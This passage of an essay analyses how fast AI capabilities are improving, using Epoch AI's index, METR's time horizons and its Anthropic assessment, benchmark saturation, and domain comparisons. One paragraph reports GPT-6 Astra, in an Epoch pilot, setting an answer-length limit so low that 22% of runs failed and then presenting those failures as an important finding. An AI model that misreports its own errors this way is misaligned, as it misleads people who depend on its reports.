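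The index's history before reasoning models also complicates Epoch AI's account. The rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models averages two very different periods. In Epoch AI's table, the non-reasoning record rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. From GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it rose at 11 points a year, not far below the pace of reasoning models. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, so an error in its score may partly explain the flat year.

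The same table shows what happened when individual developers released their first reasoning models. The rates below come from the scores of the first and last models in each period.

| Developer | Points per year before | Jump to first reasoning model | Points per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (GPT-4 to GPT-4o, August 2024) | 7.6 points in 37 days (o1-mini) | 15 (to GPT-5) |
| Anthropic | 12 (Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) | 7.5 points in 125 days (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 11 (to Claude Opus 4.5) |
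| DeepSeek | 13 (V2 to V3) | 6.6 points in 25 days (R1) | 10 (to V4 Flash, July 2026) |

A gradual change in the tests is unlikely to explain the jumps. R1 is the thinking version of V3, released 25 days later, and Epoch AI placed both on the same scale. A shift towards reasoning benchmarks could have made the jump between them look bigger, but it couldn't have created a new ability in that time. Arena ratings, which come from people's votes, also rose above their trend in 2025.

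Only OpenAI's slope became steeper, and its earlier period includes the flat year after GPT-4. Anthropic and DeepSeek were already gaining 12 or 13 points a year in 2024, before either had a reasoning model. The table has few models and each score is uncertain by several points, but it seems more likely that the pace increased in early 2024 and a one-off jump followed than that the pace increased when reasoning models arrived. Sharper benchmarks could still explain some of the faster pace in early 2024, since many of them appeared that year.

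A better test would check when each developer's trend bends, because the two explanations predict different timing. If the tests cause the bend, every developer's models should start improving faster when they reach the same level on the scale, whether that happens in 2024 or 2027, so the trends for small models and late-starting developers would bend later than the frontier's. If reasoning training causes it, each developer's trend should bend with its first reasoning model, whatever level it has reached. Data from the three developers above can't distinguish the explanations, because they all released their first reasoning models within six months of each other and from similar levels, between 129 and 134.

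Researchers could also refit METR's existing results with separate slopes for the short tasks and the HCAST tasks, and recalculate the ECI using only benchmarks that cover the whole period. If a bend remained after both changes, it would be difficult to call it an artefact.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second possible speed-up, starting in October 2025, appears in Anthropic's data. METR published an assessment on 5 November 2026, after its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included interviews with about 15 employees.

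The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results link this data to Epoch AI's public data, so a score on one index doesn't translate into a score on the other. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight line segments to AECI over time and takes the ratio of their slopes as the speed-up.

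METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Drawing on more than the index, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

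The comparison period starts in March 2024, so it already includes the arrival of reasoning models and nearly all of the faster progress that Epoch AI found. Any further doubling would come on top of that speedup, and a seam that models crossed in 2024 couldn't explain it.

The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. EconoTimes adds that METR warned of overfitting to benchmarks and of Anthropic's comparatively slow past growth, either of which could push the estimate up.

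Epoch AI's public table also shows Anthropic speeding up more than the field as a whole. Anthropic's best score rose 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 1.7 times as fast. Across all developers, the record rose 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then 18 points a year up to Fable 5, or 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic was about 3 points behind the record at the start of the later period and held it at the end, so part of its speed-up was catching up. These ratios are rough, since Anthropic's could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.1 within Fable 5's 90% interval alone.

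A single large jump could also produce a high ratio without a lasting change of pace. Claude Opus 4.8 scored less than 3 points above Opus 4.6, released 16 weeks earlier, but Fable 5 scored almost 5 points more only 12 days later. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone are consistent with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. But he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out this explanation, because including the latest of them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

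Outsiders cannot check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low, and found it plausible that those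 models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The size of the speed-up depends on what is speeding up. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which leaves out that the doubling is in the slope of a benchmark index. Cotra converts that doubling into other units:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute, so their improvement must speed up by more than a factor of two. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.
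2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments stays on its old path, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so after several months at the faster pace the increase in labour has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

The first step depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms. A factor of 2.5 to 3 implies that algorithms supplied half to two-thirds of it. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3×, the share from algorithms is about 40% and the factor rises to 3.5. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up to be as high as 12-fold, but METR gave these answers little weight because the respondents had not thought about them for long.

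Outside Anthropic, the units show little evidence of a second speed-up. Epoch AI's public index rose in a straight line from September 2024 to the summer of 2026, though Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored above that line. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time between the two that METR had found in January for recent models, which also shows no clear speed-up.

*METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 rather than speed up a second time. It accepted that horizons were growing about 10× a year, against about 3× before 2024. But it argued that developers had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low base, and that this growth would have to slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. In METR's November update, horizons are still growing about 10× a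 year.

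## Ceilings that look like slowdowns

Forecasts of a slowdown are hard to check because test scores can rise more slowly even when models are still improving at the same pace. Every test has a ceiling, where it can no longer measure improvement because models solve nearly all its tasks or because the only unsolved ones are faulty. Scores flatten as they approach it.

### The arithmetic of saturation

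Suppose a family of models gains 2 logits a year on a test, starting from −2. Its yearly scores are 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The gains are 38, 38 and 10 percentage points, and another year would add less than 2. The gains shrink because scores cannot exceed 100%, while the odds of a correct answer keep rising 7.4-fold a year.

The same arithmetic makes progress appear to speed up at the bottom of the scale. A year before the start, the family would have scored 2%, so its gain would have risen from 10 points in that first year to 38 in the next. Steady progress on a single test therefore looks like an acceleration followed by a slowdown.

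Converting the scores to log-odds removes both distortions if every question is sound. But suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions and the models never match the wrong answers. The best possible score is then 95%, or 2.94 logits, and the log-odds flatten too:

| Year | True logits | Score, no faulty questions | Score, 5% faulty | Log-odds of that score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
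| 0 | −2 | 12% | 11% | −2.06 | |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 48% | −0.10 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 84% | 1.63 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 4 | 98% | 93% | 2.63 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 2.90 | 0.26 |

The rise from 84% to 93% could mean that the models gained 2 logits on a test with 5% faulty questions, or 1 logit on a test with none. These two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of the questions on MMLU, the general knowledge test, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. The last column below corrects for this by dividing each score by 93.5% before taking the log-odds.

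| Model | MMLU score | Log-odds | Log-odds with a 93.5% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.4% | 1.85 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 88.7% | 2.06 | 2.92 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 90.2% | 2.22 | 3.31 |

The correction roughly doubles the last two gains, from 0.21 and 0.16 logits to 0.42 and 0.39. Both are still less than half the pace of about 0.9 logits a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Part of the slowdown on MMLU may therefore be real, although OpenAI's reasoning models had overtaken this line of models by 2025.

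The correction also depends heavily on the exact ceiling. GPT-4.1 would be at 2.9 logits with a ceiling of 95% and at 3.9 with a ceiling of 92%. That difference is larger than the corrected gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

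A score of 97.6% fits 41 correct answers out of 42. If the test had 42 problems throughout, the best score rose from 2 correct answers to 41, a gain of 6.7 logits, or nearly 6 a year. If the best score was instead 1 to 3 correct answers at the start and 40 or 41 at the end, the rate could be from 4.8 to 6.4 logits a year. The revision adds uncertainty because the two scores come from slightly different tests.

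A single problem has this much influence only near the ends of the scale. Going from 20 correct answers to 21 adds 0.1 logits, while going from 40 to 41 adds 0.7, and getting all 42 makes the log-odds infinite. Luck also matters more there. If the problems were equally hard and independent, a model with a true success rate of 97.6% would get a perfect score 36% of the time. A model one logit better would do so 69% of the time, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a new model is better.

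The best score on Tier 4 rose by about 93 points in 14 months and can now rise by at most 2.4. The gain over the next 14 months will therefore be at least 97% smaller, even if AI progress in mathematics speeds up.

AI models have now solved every problem in the revised tier at least once, so its ceiling is 100% and faulty problems aren't the cause here.

### METR's suite runs out of hard tasks

A time horizon has no maximum. As Lee explains, scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch together near the top, whereas METR's confidence intervals become much wider when its measure reaches its ceiling. METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, because without enough failures the results can't limit how high the horizon could be.

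METR tried to prevent this problem in January 2026 by more than doubling the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. This initially helped, lowering the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR said in the same announcement that the latest models already failed relatively few of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite nearly saturated.

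The improvement disappeared with Claude Opus 4.6. METR's first estimate was 14.5 hours, with an upper limit of 98 hours according to the newsletter Natural20. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, which lowered the estimate by 17% to 12 hours and the upper limit by a third to 66 hours. The new lower limit was 5 hours. Regularization matters most for a model like this because the penalty has more influence on the fit when there are few failures.

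Even after the correction, the upper end of the interval was 5.5 times the estimate. The interval covered 3.6 doublings, compared with 2 for GPT-5 on the same suite. At METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, 3.6 doublings is about 16 months of progress.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That limit is about half the length of the longest tasks in the suite, which take people just under 30 hours.

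In June, before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on its abilities quickly. But the model solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit through testing alone. It still judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend and probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment relied partly on the kinds of mistakes the model made, such as misreading subtle instructions, and on information from Anthropic.

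The suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, could do tasks that take a person about a working week. More than six months had passed since METR's warning. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks the best models could do would have doubled almost twice in that period, and METR's public chart could not have reliably shown the increase.

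### Why an estimate at the edge can err in either direction

METR called the measurements above 16 hours unreliable, which doesn't mean that they were too low. A simplified calculation shows how they can go wrong. Suppose all 31 of the long tasks in the January suite take people 16 hours, and a model's odds of success fall by 0.565 logits per doubling of task length, as GPT-5's do. The number of long tasks the model solves then implies a horizon:

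| Long tasks solved, out of 31 | Implied horizon | Implied horizon with one more solved |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 24 hours | 28 hours |
| 22 | 48 hours | 59 hours |
| 25 | 92 hours | 121 hours |
| 27 | 167 hours | 248 hours |
| 30 | 1,040 hours | infinite |

Each extra success adds more to the horizon than the one before. A model with a true horizon of 48 hours should solve 22 of the tasks, but it could easily solve two more or two fewer, depending on which tasks METR happened to include. Its estimated horizon would then be 73 or 33 hours.

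The real fit can be even more sensitive, because METR estimates a separate slope for each model, which a single task can also change. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

Some errors raise the estimate, such as the careless failures on short tasks in METR's experiment with Opus 4.6 or overestimates of how long the hardest tasks take people.

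Other errors push the estimate down. A long task with a broken scoring program counts as a failure for every model, and a suite with few long tasks has little to offset it. An agent may also use up its allowance of text before finishing a task it could have done, although METR checks for this. And a model that could do week-long projects gets no credit for them if the suite doesn't include any.

The false signal can therefore be a speed-up as well as a slowdown. Opus 4.6's result was twice the estimate for the previous leader from two months earlier, and Lee argues that this could be real acceleration or a statistical artefact.

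### Ways to extend the range

Adding longer tasks is the most direct solution and the most expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. At METR's usual four attempts per task, 20 such tasks would cost at least $640,000 and take 12,800 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take on a task lasting several weeks, because many would have to quit their jobs.

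Lee expected that tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours would keep the benchmark useful for at least a couple more years. But going from 30 hours to 160 takes only 2.4 doublings, or about 17 months at the original seven-month doubling time and less than 9 months at the latest one.

Estimating how long people would take is much cheaper than timing them. METR had already used estimates for most of the long tasks in its January suite, and Faisal reports that the human times in the November suite are mostly estimates. This makes the unit less meaningful, because "a 40-hour task" used to be one that people had finished in about 40 hours and is now often one that an expert thinks they would. An expert may also judge a task's length by how difficult it looks, in which case the horizon partly measures the expert's sense of difficulty.

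Item response models, such as the Rasch model, don't need data on how long tasks take humans, so evaluators can place a new task on the scale without paying anyone to do it. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the abilities from such a model directly when there is reason to doubt that time horizons measure what people want them to. The drawback is that the scale has no natural unit, so most readers won't understand an ability of 3.1 the way they understand eight hours of work.

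Item response models also can't supply information that the tasks don't provide. If every AI solves a task, or none does, the results set only an upper or lower limit on its difficulty. To convert difficulty into hours, evaluators need a curve linking it to human time, and nobody knows the curve's shape beyond the current 30 hours.

Fitting one shared slope to all the models makes the newest model's estimate steadier, because data from models with more failures then help determine the slope. This assumes that the newest model's success rate falls with task length in the same way as theirs.

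People can also grade work that a computer can't check. In METR's November test of whether models could design useful AI evaluations, Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", Faisal reports, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. These grades leave plenty of room for better models, but they only rank models, so nobody knows whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is larger than the next one. A pass mark can also be so high that it hides progress. None of Hong's six models met Epoch AI's employee standard, so a test that reported only whether a model met it would show no progress until one passed.

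### False jumps from harder tests

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one can make steady progress look like a speedup. Suppose that for the family of models that gains 2 logits a year, evaluators switch after year 3 to a test that is 6 logits harder. On the old test, the models gained 10 points in year 3 and would have gained less than 2 in year 4. On the new test, they score 12% in year 3, 50% in year 4 and 88% in year 5. Measured progress jumps from 10 points a year to 38, though the models still gain 2 logits a year.

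Progress also looked faster when attention moved from MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test that covers a similar range of subjects. MMLU scores rose by 1.5 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. According to Lee, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 13.4% at its launch in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026, a gain of 31 points. Progress looks about 20 times as fast on the new test when measured in points, but about 4 times as fast in log-odds after correcting for MMLU's faulty questions (1.65 logits against 0.39). Some of the remaining difference is probably real, since the scores on the new test come from reasoning models.

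Designers can make the jump larger by keeping only the questions that current models got wrong. Those models then start near zero partly because of bad luck, so a new model that is no better will answer a few questions correctly, and its higher score will look like progress.

When METR changed its task suite in January, GPT-5's time horizon came out 0.63 doublings longer on the new tasks than on the old ones. If METR had kept GPT-5's old result and tested only later models on the new suite, the change of tasks alone would have added nearly three months of apparent progress to the chart. Testing the same models on both suites reveals such a shift, but that isn't always possible. Some older models were no longer publicly available, and others would have needed a substantially different setup.

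### Telling a ceiling from a slowdown

Scores that level off well below 100% suggest that a test has faulty questions. The models that went from 84% to 93% should reach 94.8% the next year if they are gaining 2 logits a year on a test with 5% faulty questions, but 97.4% if they are gaining 1 logit a year on a sound test. An audit of the questions that every strong model misses can confirm that they are faulty. A score above the limit set by the faulty questions is suspicious, because a model is most likely to match wrong answers if it has seen the answer key.

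Weaker models can also help distinguish a ceiling from a real slowdown. If the leaders are near a test's ceiling, their gains shrink while models a year or two behind keep their old pace until they reach the same score. If the methods all developers use are yielding less, the weaker models' gains should shrink at about the same time. But weaker models may keep improving by copying the leaders, so their progress doesn't rule out a slowdown at the frontier.

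A harder test that the same models have taken gives better evidence, provided the leaders score between about 20% and 80% on it. If their log-odds on that test are still rising at the previous rate, the old test has saturated. For example, the 2.4 points left on Tier 4 can't show whether progress has slowed, but the record on Epoch AI's index rose by 12 points between April and November 2026.

Time horizons need a different check, because their ceiling appears as uncertainty instead of a maximum score. An evaluator can leave out one task at a time and see how far the estimate moves. If leaving out a single task moves it by as much as the apparent slowdown, the data can't establish a slowdown. Fitting an S-shaped curve doesn't help much, since its early part looks exponential and, as METR notes, small differences in the data can lead to wildly different predictions of where it levels off.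 Opus 4.6's interval was so wide that METR's January suite might not have distinguished a next model with the same true horizon from one with a horizon three doublings longer.

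## Rates of progress in different domains

A single doubling time or number of points a year can describe AI progress as a whole only if every kind of work improves at the same pace. Most of the rates so far come from software, mathematics and exam-style questions, so they can't show whether it does. Studies of other work find very large differences in how well models do, but whether the pace of improvement also differs depends on the unit used to measure it.

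### Time horizons on nine other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. METR ran almost no new experiments because, for each benchmark, it needed only public scores for many leading models and some estimate of how long the questions take people.

Many leaderboards publish only one percentage per model, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and the slope of the success curve. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling of task length, about the average on its own suite, and found the horizon at which the predicted score equalled the real one. On its own suite, this method usually came within 25% of the full method. It is less accurate where the true slope is different. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a much steeper curve, it greatly overestimated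 o4-mini's horizon from its high score and made growth look too fast.

The human times are rough too. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they came from one METR researcher, who tried 28 problems and solved 24. For LiveCodeBench, the same researcher used approximate times from practising for job interviews.

| Domain | Horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
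| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | 4× to 64× |
| Computer use (clicking through websites and programs) | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar | similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance software | not comparable | about 20 months | 1.5× |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | | |

METR considers any single row noisy, but found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

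A large difference in level can go with a small difference in rate, as in computer use. METR put computer use about two years behind the leading group. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or one every 4.3 months over two years, which is close to METR's doubling time for software in that period. The tasks are easy for people. Epoch AI notes that on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, people scored about 73% with a median time of 112 seconds, when the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. In a sample of failures, more than three-quarters involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

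The driving figure is the outlier and the least comparable. METR used the average distance a car travels before the driver has to take over, based on data that a tracking website collected from Tesla owners. The figure covers only Tesla's system, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead.

The method failed on video questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated this decline and found that the score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but that doesn't mean the model could do 17 hours of human work. People can skip to the part of a video they need, so its length is a poor estimate of how long a question takes them. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 video questions that records how much footage each answer requires. Each doubling of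 the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

Whenever success fell by less than 0.25 logits per doubling of task length for more than half the models, METR judged the link between the time humans need for a task and model success too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful.

### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

The broadest evidence on ordinary work comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They then collected up to two concrete examples of each task, for a total of 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example, and people with experience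 of that work rated the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 matches the average worker, and a 9 is better than the average worker.

The models scored at least 7 on 60% of the examples, at least 8 on 49.7%, and 9 on 27%. Longer tasks were only slightly harder. Making a task ten times as long lowered the log-odds of an acceptable answer by 0.27, a drop of about 6.6 percentage points from a 60% success rate. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's original data, the same increase in length lowered the log-odds by 1.08, four times as much.

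Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, frontier models went from about 60% to just over 70% on tasks that take people an hour and a half. In task length, that pace is a doubling every 2.7 months, slightly shorter than the 89 days that METR found for models since 2024 on its January 2026 suite. Converting it to logits gives a very different impression:

1. A doubling every 2.7 months is 4.4 doublings a year.
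2. At 0.27 logits per tenfold increase in length, each doubling is worth 0.08 logits.
3. The models therefore gained about 0.36 logits a year.

At GPT-5's 0.565 logits per doubling, METR's doubling times for models since 2024 (89 to 109 days) convert to 1.9 to 2.3 logits a year on METR's tasks. Performance on the O\*NET tasks therefore improved faster than performance on software tasks when measured in task length, but five or six times more slowly when measured in log-odds.

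The disagreement goes further within the survey itself. The last column below is the same conversion, with the slope for each level of quality:

| Quality of answer | Doubling time of task length | Time for the failure rate to halve | Logits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without edits | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years | 0.36 |
| At least as good as the average worker | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years | 0.39 |
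| Better than the average worker | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years | 0.47 |

In the same fit, progress on the best work is the fastest of the three when measured by doubling time and the slowest when measured by failure rate. The curve for the best work is the flattest, so a small upward shift greatly increases the task length at a given success rate. Success on the best work is also rare, and when most attempts fail, a given gain in logits removes a smaller share of the failures.

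Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates, because even a slight rise in an almost flat curve would give an extremely short doubling time. METR's rule supports this choice. It sets a minimum slope for calculating a time horizon, and the loss of 0.08 logits per doubling of task length is a third of that minimum. Even personal care, the job family with the steepest curve, reaches only 0.12, so these data don't meet METR's standard for calculating a time horizon.

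Careless ratings would make the gain in logits look too small, since they pull every success rate towards the middle. They would affect the doubling time much less, because it is the logits lost per doubling of task time divided by the logits gained per year, and careless ratings shrink both. Errors in the reported task times make the doubling time too short, because they flatten the curve without hiding the yearly gain. Mertens and colleagues calculate that these errors would have to reach a median factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's slope, which is implausible.

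Average success varied less between fields than one might expect, from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair (counting only the text-based parts of those jobs). In about half of the job families, task length had no detectable effect on success. Computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of 0.29, close to the average, so the subject alone can't explain METR's steep curve. Mertens and colleagues suspect that the kind of task explains the difference. Much of METR's suite consists of finding a particular bug or implementing a known algorithm, where the result is right or wrong, while many O\*NET tasks have a range of acceptable answers.

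Their most useful finding on whether AI is improving at a single rate is that newer models improved by broadly similar amounts in nearly every job family. This is decent evidence of a common pace across text-based work, but it covers only a narrow version of that work. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, answers were limited to 700 words, and the models could not open files or ask a colleague a question.

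### Paid projects and expert questions

Scores on two harder tests have risen much faster. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in January 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 74.2%.

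| Test | Period | Best score | Gain in logits | Logits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 to November 2026 | 2.5% to 41.3% | 3.3 | about 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 to November 2026 | 8% to 74.2% | 3.5 | about 2 |
| O\*NET tasks of 1.5 hours | Second quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 60% to 70% | 0.4 | about 0.4 |

The table covers different years, and the scores come from different setups. Claude Fable 5.2 had tools for Humanity's Last Exam, and Anthropic ran it at high effort on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so some of both gains may come from using more resources for each answer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* gives 13.4% as the best score on Humanity's Last Exam at launch, and starting from that score would lower the rate to 1.6 logits a year. The starting score on the Remote Labor Index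 corresponds to success on only 6 of its 240 projects. The next best model in Anthropic's table scores about 21% on that index, and using it as the end point instead of Claude Fable 5.2 would reduce the gain from 3.3 logits to 2.3.

Differences in discrimination could account for the remaining gap between those two tests. The same gain on Epoch AI's index corresponds to 2.6 times as many logits on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML, so a ratio of 3 to 2 is unsurprising. The O\*NET figure is harder to explain this way because it would require a slope of about 0.025 logits per index point, a third of WeirdML's. FrontierMath Tier 4 is at the other extreme, at nearly 6 logits a year.

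### Work that people have to grade

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models' judgement in two ways. The models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people, according to Newsroom America.

The evaluation designs still improved from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it within a year. This is compatible with the staff's verdict if a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR. Because such grades only rank models, nobody can compare that year's progress with the growth in METR's time horizon, which doubles three times a year.

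Epoch AI has tried something similar with its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks such as planning a research project and designing a graphic, and graded the results by the standards Epoch AI applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

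The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's house style, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

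No model met the employee standard in Hong's November round either, although that round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two rounds were only a few weeks apart, which is too short a time to estimate a rate of progress.

The scoring rule also affects how fast such work appears to improve. Suppose that a task has ten requirements, that a model meets each of them independently, and that an employer accepts only work that meets all ten:

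| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average score | Share of tasks the employer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |

Between the first two rows, the average score gains 0.8 logits and the share of accepted tasks gains 2.2. Real requirements aren't independent, so the numbers are only illustrative. But the Remote Labor Index judges whole projects, which may partly explain why its scores rose so quickly from such a low start. It also means that the leaders' 65% doesn't put them two-thirds of the way to automation. Hong and colleagues give the same warning, and add that the models may have met the easier requirements first.

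Epoch AI also removed a basic charting task from the set because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably in one attempt. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average will understate progress.

### Explanations for the uneven rates

The usual explanation for uneven progress is that some kinds of work are easier to check automatically. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a computer can score a program or a proof far more easily than a research plan. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons points out that anything a computer can grade can also become a training task. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, a benchmark would therefore have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects first that the tasks are unrealistic, and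 the first difference from real work that it cites from METR's own paper is automatic scoring. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America, though people disagree about what the gap means.

Most of this evidence concerns how well models perform, and the evidence on how fast they improve is mixed. A computer can grade the computer-use tasks, yet models were far behind on them while improving at a similar rate. People grade the freelance projects, and scores on them have risen by more logits a year than scores on METR's tasks. If the scores are comparable, skills that models learned on checkable tasks have carried over to at least some work that a computer can't check. The O\*NET survey is the main evidence against this, but its models date from 2025 or earlier, before most of the rise on the Remote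 Labor Index.

Developers also concentrate on some domains, and benchmark designers may follow them. METR thinks people plausibly build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, in which case its nine rates would overstate the typical rate across all work. It had little data on domains with short time horizons, and it warns that the date of full automation will probably depend on the last skills to be automated.

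The remaining possible explanation is that the time a task takes people can be a bad guide to how hard it is for an AI. Epoch AI notes that two-minute tasks on OSWorld were too hard for models that could quickly retrieve information from texts that would take people days to read. Price is no better a guide than video length. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, METR found that the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. The link between human time and difficulty for AI can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, questions that took experts longer were harder for GPT-4 Turbo but hardly any harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

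On METR's software tasks, by contrast, Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans is generally a good indicator of how hard it is for AI, except for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. Doubling time is therefore a reasonable unit for software but a poor one for much other work, and some of the variation in published doubling times comes from the unit rather than the models.

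An index fitted separately to each domain avoids human time altogether, and Epoch AI now publishes two. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

| Model | Overall index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
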